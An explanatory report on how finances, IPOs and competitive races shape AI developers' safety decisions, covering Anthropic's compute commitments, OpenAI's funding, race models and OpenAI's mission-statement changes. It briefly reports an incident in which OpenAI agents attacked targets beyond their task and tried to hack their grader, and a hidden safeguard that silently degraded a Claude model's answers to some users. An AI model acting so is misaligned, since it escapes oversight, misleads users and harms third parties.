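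Amodei said in December 2025 that the contracts have to be so long because Anthropic must arrange computing capacity years before it knows what that capacity will earn. If it reserves too little, customers go to competitors, and if it reserves too much, it can't pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that he described planning around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what the company thinks possible.

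Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show the cost of reserving too little computing capacity. Revenue was $17.0 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to two expenses disclosed in the amended prospectus. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. The charge involved no cash, and without it Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is not a sign of distress. However, a developer that wants to be free to stop buying computing at short notice has to pay more for it.

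### Why the reported totals differ

Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in the October prospectus, so readers added up the contracts themselves. Kahn (2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), Tully (2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and Mowshowitz each reached a different total. Anthropic published its own total a week later and has since raised it.

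| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $145 billion | Deals with Amazon, Google and SpaceX known by mid-2026 | Inter Capital |
| At least $475 billion | Future cloud purchases | Kahn, 26 October |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases | Tully, 27 October |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and leases of chips | Kahn, 26 October |
| About $800 billion | Compute commitments in the first prospectus | Mowshowitz, 28 October |
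| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September | Anthropic's filing of 2 November, via Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated | Anthropic's filing of 10 November, via EconoTimes |

The smallest figure combines $100 billion for Amazon and $45 billion for SpaceX. It includes nothing for Google, whose deal had no published price. The later totals differ mainly in how many leases and recent contracts they include. The commitments were also growing. In the week between the first prospectus and the amendment, the amount promised to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

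Amazon's contract lasts ten years, while Google and Broadcom will supply chips from 2027 to 2031. SpaceX receives $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Tully calculated that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion he counted, and must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity.

Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The burden is lighter than that ratio suggests, because the payments stretch to 2045 and revenue has been growing very fast. In the year to September 2027, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion, slightly more than the $67.8 billion it would take in if revenue stayed at the third quarter's level. By the end of 2030 it will have incurred $451.6 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year. The rest averages only about $30 billion a year from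 2031 to 2045.

### What a late release costs

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, according to Kahn, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Anthropic tells investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has started offering discounts to customers who agree to a minimum spend over several years, which would shift some of the risk to those customers.

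Revenue also depends heavily on new models. Cape Fear Advisors noted that models Anthropic released in the six months to 30 September accounted for over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Without these models, some customers would have stayed with older ones, but others would have gone to a competitor.

If a safety problem delayed Anthropic's next model by three months, revenue would stay at $17.0 billion for the quarter instead of rising by another $5.4 billion, as it did between the second and third quarters. Lower sales would not reduce the company's computing bill, because its contracts set fixed payments that average about $17.7 billion a quarter over the coming year. The company could use the idle chips for more testing at little extra cost.

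A loss of $5.4 billion would not endanger Anthropic. Tully put its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion (Mowshowitz put them at $131 billion), and the two share sales in November brought in about $118 billion before fees. Together, Tully's figure and the share sales come to roughly $240 billion, a little over a quarter of the total commitments.

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, the company would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030 and owe $452 billion under its contracts. Its cash would cover the gap of about $163 billion and leave $76 billion, or about $18 billion a year, for costs other than computing, which ran at roughly $10 billion a year in the first half of 2026. But if revenue fell by half and stayed there, the gap would be over $300 billion and the cash would run out before 2031.

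Under these contracts, Anthropic could delay a model by months, even several times, but it has very little room to stop competing for the best model, since customers would probably not keep paying for ageing ones. This calculation assumes that Anthropic signs no further contracts, but Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

### OpenAI has less room

OpenAI is in a weaker position, and investors have begun to hold back. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts that at 80% more than the company forecast in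 January. OpenAI has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Latest reported quarterly operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Cash | About $240 billion after the share sale | $130 billion |
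| Computing | $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments | Plans of $750–856 billion |
| Sale of shares to the public | November 2026 | Postponed, now planned for 2027 |

The figure for OpenAI's loss comes from a *Financial Times* report cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI's computing figures are harder to compare with Anthropic's because they are spending plans, which a company can change more easily than a contract. In February, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion. By July it had raised this to $750 billion by 2030, according to *OpenAI flambe* (Rochefort, 2026), but *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reported $856 billion from a presentation that same month. The two July figures may cover different years or different items. According to the presentation, OpenAI would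 also use up $278 billion of cash, more than twice what it has now, so the plan depends on outside funding.

At this year's rate of use, OpenAI's cash would last almost three years, but the company is trying to complete a funding round and prepare a share sale, so it has to care what investors think of its next quarter. It filed preliminary papers for the share sale in June, and Altman said in September that it had delayed the plan. Since then OpenAI has expanded its advertising and its partnerships with Amazon's cloud and Salesforce, and reversed a decision to stop supplying models to the coding company Cursor. These are ordinary commercial responses to slow growth, and none of them shows that OpenAI relaxed a safety test.

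### When $100 billion of profit counted as AGI

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, then its largest backer, once affected how it defined its goal, AGI. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved it once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to receive.

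The test mattered because Microsoft was due to lose its rights to OpenAI's newest technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The financial threshold meant that OpenAI's board could not end those rights early by declaring success, because the company first had to become enormously profitable. Under this definition, a system that outperformed people at everything but was too dangerous to sell would not have counted as AGI, while a much weaker product with enough customers might have.

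In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and include models made after AGI. Most of the money that had depended on the definition of AGI no longer did, but OpenAI took on a large fixed cost by agreeing to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

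The old clause is weak evidence about OpenAI's beliefs, since lawyers often need a measurable threshold and profit is easy to measure. But it shows that an investor's need for a predictable return could determine how a binding contract defined AGI, while the public Charter defined it by what the systems could do.

### What founders and employees stand to gain

Anthropic's seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). At the offer price of $83, each stake was worth just under $20 billion. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put every stake above $20 billion two days after trading began. On 4 December the shares stood 45% above the offer price, which made each stake worth about $29 billion, and every one-dollar fall in the price costs each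 founder about $240 million on paper.

The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion between them. That averages about $44 million each, though early recruits presumably hold far more than recent ones. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told NPR that so much new wealth would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

Anthropic's shareholders can't sell all their shares at once. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the next dates when shareholders, including outside investors, can sell more: 303 million shares on 15 December and again on 5 January, then 353 million on 19 January and again on 2 February. Another 1.7 billion become available shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, and more after later results. The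 founders have to wait longest, up to a year for some of their shares.

Many of these dates follow an earnings report, so thousands of people who work on the models have a personal reason to want good news at those times. The incentive should weaken as they sell shares and diversify, so it will be strongest in the first year after the listing, when the company is also promising to take as long as safety requires.

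Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The title of *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) comes from the prospectus, where Anthropic explains that the pledges aren't legally binding. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

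A founder who keeps the pledge would still have about $4 billion at the offer price, and the difference between $4 billion and $20 billion probably wouldn't change anyone's decisions much. The pledge makes greed a less convincing explanation of the founders' conduct, but they still have a reason to want a higher share price, because it would mean more money for the causes they care about.

Anthropic's corporate giving is also tied to the value of its shares. The company put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. TechCrunch reported that the first such increase would come at about $124.50 a share, and in early December the price was within 4% of that. The company also matches employees' donations of shares, contributing three for every one that long-serving staff pledge. These donations could do a great deal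 of good, but they also mean that a costly delay would take money from charity as well as from shareholders. Idealistic staff may find the loss to charity harder to accept.

### The argument that money buys independence

Amodei answered these worries on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He argued that the share sale strengthened the company's resolve by improving its finances.

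He has a good case as far as Anthropic's present finances go. A developer with $240 billion can refuse a customer or postpone a model without asking anyone for money, which OpenAI can't easily do. Anthropic also generated about $3.45 billion in cash after capital spending in the first half of 2026, so it doesn't need another funding round to survive.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubts that this is enough. He told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will then have reasons to press the company. Even when shareholders can't outvote the founders, a low share price can hurt the company by making its employees' stock worth less and future capital more expensive. Cash also protects a company only until it is spent. If Anthropic uses the proceeds to support another few hundred billion dollars of contracts, it will be larger but no freer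 from commercial pressure.

Both accounts are plausible today because Anthropic has had the money for only a few weeks, but they predict different behavior. If the money makes Anthropic more independent, the length of a safety delay should depend on test results, not on whether an earnings report or share sale is near. Anthropic would also keep a reserve large enough to survive a long pause and sign contracts that let it suspend payments or resell capacity. If the pressure for revenue is stronger, delays should shorten as the bills grow, especially between late 2027 and 2030, when payments average about $117 billion a year.

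It would be better to compare one company's decisions when it was short of money with its decisions when it had plenty than to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, which also differ in leadership and culture. Outsiders would need to see the revenue forecast managers had when they set a release date, and whether the managers changed the date or the tests after the forecast slipped.

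## How competition changes the cost of being careful

A company with enough cash can afford to hold back a model, but it may lose its lead if its rivals don't wait. At a conference in November 2026, according to NPR, Altman called the contest between AI developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war". He said this was bad and that the moment called for more caution. Leaders who agree with him may still be less careful than they would like, because a company that slows down alone bears all the losses from the delay, and a less careful rival may overtake it.

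### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

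| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner, whoever it is, causes a disaster | 0 |

Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

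Suppose e and μ are both 1, and neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its AI works in 90% of those cases. Its expected payoff rises to 0.536, and its rival's falls to 0.405. The rival does better by lowering its safety too, and the first team then lowers its own again.

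They stop when both have reached 0.5, where each gets 0.25. A team that went down to 0.4 would get 0.238, because the extra disasters would outweigh the extra wins, and one that went back up to 0.6 would get 0.243. Half of all races now end in disaster, and both teams do half as well as they would have if both had stayed careful. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more.

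Money affects the model through e, which is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and a disaster. Suppose a company values coming second at 0 and a disaster at −100. If winning is worth 10, e is 10 ÷ 110, or about 0.09. If winning is worth 100, e is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. A bigger prize therefore makes companies take more risk in this model, even if their leaders fear disaster as much as before. The value of e depends on the prize that companies expect, so a market figure that nobody inside the company believes would have no effect.

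Winning matters less if the losers get part of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and adds a promise by developers to give away much of any extraordinary profit. Rivals have less reason to fear coming second if they, or causes they care about, benefit from the gift.

### What makes the race more dangerous

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

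| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With the importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI made a similar promise in its Charter, to assist a rival that was near AGI.

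They were more surprised to find that the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.6. With e at 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions. With e at 0.5, it can maintain 0.6, because the rival would no longer gain by winning with a much more dangerous system. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so if the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

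The model offers only limited reassurance about Altman's fog of war, because it assumes that each team correctly predicts how careful the others will be, while real companies have to guess. In the two-team example, a team that wrongly expected its rival to choose a safety level of 0.25 would lower its own from 0.5 to about 0.42. Secrecy about precautions therefore increases the danger, even though secrecy about capabilities can reduce it. This is a reason to let outsiders inspect safety work without publishing technical progress.

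In this model, a worse disaster should make companies more careful because it lowers e. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead finds that if the disadvantage of coming second is large enough, the players race however large the catastrophe is, and deploy their systems early as if the risk did not exist. A company that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the shared risk whether or not it waits, so fear of the catastrophe gives it little reason to wait. If this is right, a chief executive's sincere warnings about extinction are weak evidence of how long the company will hold back a model.

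Other assumptions give more hopeful results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models countries instead of companies and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A government can also impose rules on every company in its territory.

Armstrong and colleagues derived these results from assumptions, without measuring how any company behaves. Their model assumes a single race with one winner. Real developers release a new AI system every few months, several of them make money at once, and a small failure can frighten everyone before a large one happens. The model explains why good intentions may not be enough, but its percentages are not estimates of the actual danger.

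### When markets reward care

A company's incentive to be careful also depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a different race, in which safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, but the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. A careful company then has some reason to wait, because a careless rival may ruin itself. Leaked customer data or an agent that deletes a client's files roughly fits this model, but a pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful system would hurt the careful company too.

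Customers will pay for care if they would suffer the harm themselves and can judge the product before they buy it. Anthropic has found some buyers like this. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, says the company offered its Claude Mythos model only to about 200 vetted organisations in more than fifteen countries, and argues that restricted access became part of the model's appeal. But usefulness seems to matter more to most customers. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models did worse than rivals' in practical use, and some customers also had concerns about how it retained their data.

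Reputation depends even more on what outsiders can see. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard that made the model give worse answers, without notice, to anyone it classified as using it to develop a rival's frontier system. Within hours, researchers found the safeguard described in a 319-page document. About a day later Anthropic made it visible and apologised, though it kept the restriction. Outside scrutiny worked quickly, but only because the company had described the practice in a document others could read.

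SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. Investors later valued the company at $965 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* concludes that the market "cannot price the safety that lives in a training decision". The rise in value doesn't prove that, since fast-growing revenue could have outweighed any penalty for a poor grade. But the essay is probably right that few customers or investors can tell how carefully a company trained a model, especially if nothing has gone wrong yet.

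Legal liability can make a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it, as long as they can identify the company and prove its fault in court. It works less well for very large disasters, because the damage can exceed what the company is worth and the courts themselves might not survive. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but a company worth $1.5 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is $15 billion. Liability therefore gives it reason to spend only about a seventh as much on prevention as the danger would justify.

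Liability is becoming a real cost for AI companies. NPR reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 because its agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He also thinks that liability alone won't ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

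With insurance, developers could pay a yearly premium for the risk of a lawsuit that might be years away. This would reward care only if insurers could tell safe developers from unsafe ones and charge them different premiums. Insurers would also need enough money to cover the losses, so insurance suits frequent, moderate accidents much better than a single disaster that hits all their customers at once.

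### The "race to the top"

In response to the race models, Anthropic argues that a company can turn being careful into an advantage. Amodei says this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using "market-like forces" to spread it, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and its practices attract staff its rivals also want to hire.

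Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, because a few researchers can matter a great deal to a developer. But Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread this way, and he has an obvious interest in people believing the story.

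In the race model, precautions always slow a team down. Amodei is in effect arguing that they also help a company regain some of that speed by attracting better staff and more customers. If the two teams in the example above regained a quarter of the lost speed, they would choose a safety level of 0.67 instead of 0.5. If they regained half, they would choose complete safety. The market therefore doesn't have to make up for all the lost speed, but it does have to reward the precautions that matter. Rewarding precautions that merely look good would change how companies present themselves without reducing the risk.

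Mowshowitz sees that weakness in recruitment. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice it is proud of, and other companies may then overestimate how much the practice matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. If Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, spreading them does not justify faster progress towards superintelligence.

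Amodei says a leading company has more influence over the others, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. He also says the approach works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz uses this concession against him, since it weakens the case for racing to be first.

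In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is very useful for influencing policy. But CA23 thinks Anthropic's actual strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for a pause. On current evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In the race model, too, a small lead leaves little room for safety.

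### Slowing down together

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that safety research needed more time, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

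Calls for a slowdown had made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each company gives independent inspectors roughly the access that its employees have, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents. Anthropic committed to doing this alone.
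- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments.
- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify that everyone complies.

The plan fits the race model well. In the example, both teams double their expected payoff if they move together from 0.5 to complete safety. Amodei likewise says that companies could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Each side would still gain by secretly cheating, which is why inspection comes first. The companies need government help partly because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

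Some employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers had already asked for this in a July 2026 letter, writing that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (Reece, 2026). Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. He objects to letting the industry police itself. A shared speed limit would tend to protect whoever was ahead when it began, and could protect established developers from newcomers. Support from rivals suggests the plan didn't serve Anthropic alone, though Anthropic and its rivals might all welcome a rule that kept newcomers out.

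### The prospectus and the pledge

Six weeks later Anthropic published its prospectus. Mowshowitz took it to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would do the rest of the pacing only if the whole industry did. That reading is consistent with the September essay, which made only the first step unilateral. It also matches what Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said earlier in 2026, when the company dropped a commitment to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes him as seeing no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

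At the listing in November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety required, and he attached no such condition. He introduced the promise by saying, "To state it unequivocally, we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems".

The two positions can be reconciled, since Anthropic could hold back any model until it was confident the model was safe, yet refuse to slow its overall progress unless others did the same. They would conflict if a rival released a stronger system while Anthropic still had doubts about its own. The pledge would then require Anthropic to wait, but Anthropic decides what counts as confidence, and pressure from a rival could lead it to lower that standard without openly breaking the pledge.

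Recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, makes the conflict more likely. It is the activity Amodei most wants to slow, and he said in his September essay that it must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". But in the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds at this.

Anthropic has since done more on its own than Mowshowitz's reading implied. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called this "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will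 also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Some critics think these steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days after each would add 84 days.

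*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research during those six weeks, so it could lose a good part of its lead while slowing the technology very little.

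## How mission statements have been rewritten

Amodei's promise that Anthropic will take as long as safety requires is only weeks old, so its wording has had no time to change, but older statements of purpose have been rewritten. OpenAI's are the easiest to follow because its nonprofit parent must describe its mission every year on a public tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024. Willison explains that the description has legal weight because the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption.

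### What OpenAI told the tax authority

The argument about OpenAI's mission began with two of its tax returns. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, signed on 13 November 2024, gives the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, twenty days after announcing its restructuring. In that return, the mission is the single sentence now on OpenAI's website, which does not include the word "safely" or mention financial return.

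The earlier returns changed in smaller steps. In the return for 2016, which Civic Intelligence reproduces, OpenAI hoped to build AI "as part of a larger community" and to "openly share our plans and capabilities". It used nearly the same words when it registered in California in 2017. It cut them from the return for 2018, which it signed in November 2019, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm eight months earlier, and a company with investors has an obvious reason to keep its plans to itself. But OpenAI had already given another reason in its 2018 Charter, which said it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce how much it published.

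The return for 2021 reflects a bigger change in what the company did. OpenAI had previously wanted to "help the world build" safe AI technology. In the text that Intellispect gives for 2021, its goal was to "develop and responsibly deploy" that technology itself. AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* recounts that when OpenAI applied for tax exemption in 2016, it told the IRS that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". During 2020, according to its return for that year, OpenAI began letting approved developers build its GPT-3 model into their apps, about a year before the mission statement changed.

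OpenAI added "safely" in the return for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT, and kept it for 2023, so the word appeared in only two of the nine returns. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that it was in every earlier filing, but her own list of the wording by year shows that it wasn't. The list also has six versions, which makes five changes, not six. Part of the confusion may come from a similar phrase, "safe AI technology", which OpenAI used in all eight returns from 2016 to 2023. OpenAI removed this long-standing reference to safety in 2024, but most of the coverage is about "safely". The clause about financial return was equally old.

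Other passages in the returns suggest that the change was less sudden. In the 2022 return's account of the year's achievements, OpenAI described its related companies as legally bound to follow principles of safety and broad benefit "unencumbered by profit incentives". It dropped that description from the 2023 return, a year before it changed the mission. The 2024 return still mentions building AI that "safely benefits humanity" in a passage about setting up its Safety and Security Committee, so if OpenAI meant to remove the phrase from the form, it missed this instance.

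### Whether the restructuring caused the deletion

The main critic of the change is Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability. He noticed the missing word while reading the 2024 return. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he points out that the change coincided with OpenAI becoming a more profit-focused business, and he sees the change as a clear sign that the company now puts profit ahead of safe products. He also cites a report by Platformer, a technology publication, that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

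The restructuring of October 2025 can't have inspired the wording in the 2024 return, because OpenAI had already been using it for seven and a half years. OpenAI's Charter says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and apart from a definition of AGI in the middle, the sentence is the same as in the return. The Charter came out by 10 April 2018, the date of The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

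The restructuring could still have caused OpenAI to put that sentence on the tax form. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) planned to make its mission the legal purpose of the new public benefit corporation, and lawyers setting up two linked organisations with one mission would want the same text for both. If so, the restructuring prompted OpenAI to delete "safely", and the deletion is almost no evidence of how the company ranked safety against profit. Lawyers may also have disliked the word because OpenAI faces several lawsuits over harm to users, and a promise of safety in a signed government form is useful to a plaintiff. No public document shows which of these explanations is right.

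OpenAI's account of its mission's history suggests that the tax form was out of date. In the same December 2024 post, it treated the clause about financial return as a goal from its early days and wrote that it "rephrased" its mission in 2019, when it created the for-profit arm. Yet six weeks earlier it had signed a return that included almost the same clause in its current mission. OpenAI may plausibly have forgotten to update the paragraph, although, according to its 2022 return, the board reviews and approves the whole form. It may also have kept the old words because they suited an organisation that wanted to remain exempt from tax, in which case financial incentives could explain both why it kept the clause and why it later removed it.

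OpenAI's tax returns described it as unconstrained by any need for financial return. This was literally defensible, because the filings cover only the nonprofit parent, which sold nothing and had total revenue of $44,485 in 2022. But as a description of OpenAI as a whole, it had been wrong for years. In late 2024, investors put in $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company. The tax return OpenAI signed that November still included the clause. On this point, the shorter 2025 mission is more accurate than the one it replaced.

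The need for capital explains the loss of the financial clause much better than the loss of "safely". When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, its stated mission didn't mention being free from financial pressure, and it said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The same day, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the new structure was meant "in particular to raise more capital". A company can't take billions from investors who want a return and still claim that it doesn't need to produce one. But the 2019 mission did mention safety, and OpenAI planned to fulfil that mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

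An older version of OpenAI's website complicates this defence. It gave OpenAI's mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits widely. The page is undated but mentions 60 researchers and engineers. OpenAI's tax returns list 52 employees for 2016 and 113 for 2018, so the page probably dates from about 2017. OpenAI therefore once had safety in the main sentence of its public mission, and moved it to the next sentence when it wrote the Charter, before it had any outside shareholders. However, OpenAI has since disclosed that its founders were discussing a for-profit company by late 2017, and in the Charter it expected to need "substantial resources", so the prospect of investment can't be ruled out as an influence.

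The move also has a reason unrelated to money. A mission to build safe AGI fails if someone else builds it first. Under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others succeed, which is consistent with its promise to stop competing with a rival that was close to AGI and start assisting it.

Ebrahim also argues, without relying on anyone's motives, that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards to account for safety if neither organisation's mission mentions it. The mission's content matters more because the restructuring terms require the company's board to consider only the mission when it decides safety and security questions. OpenAI could reply that an unsafe AGI wouldn't benefit all of humanity. That is true of a catastrophe, but much less clear for a product that helps most users and seriously harms a few. If the mission included "safely", a critic could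 at least object to such a product without first weighing its benefits against the harm.

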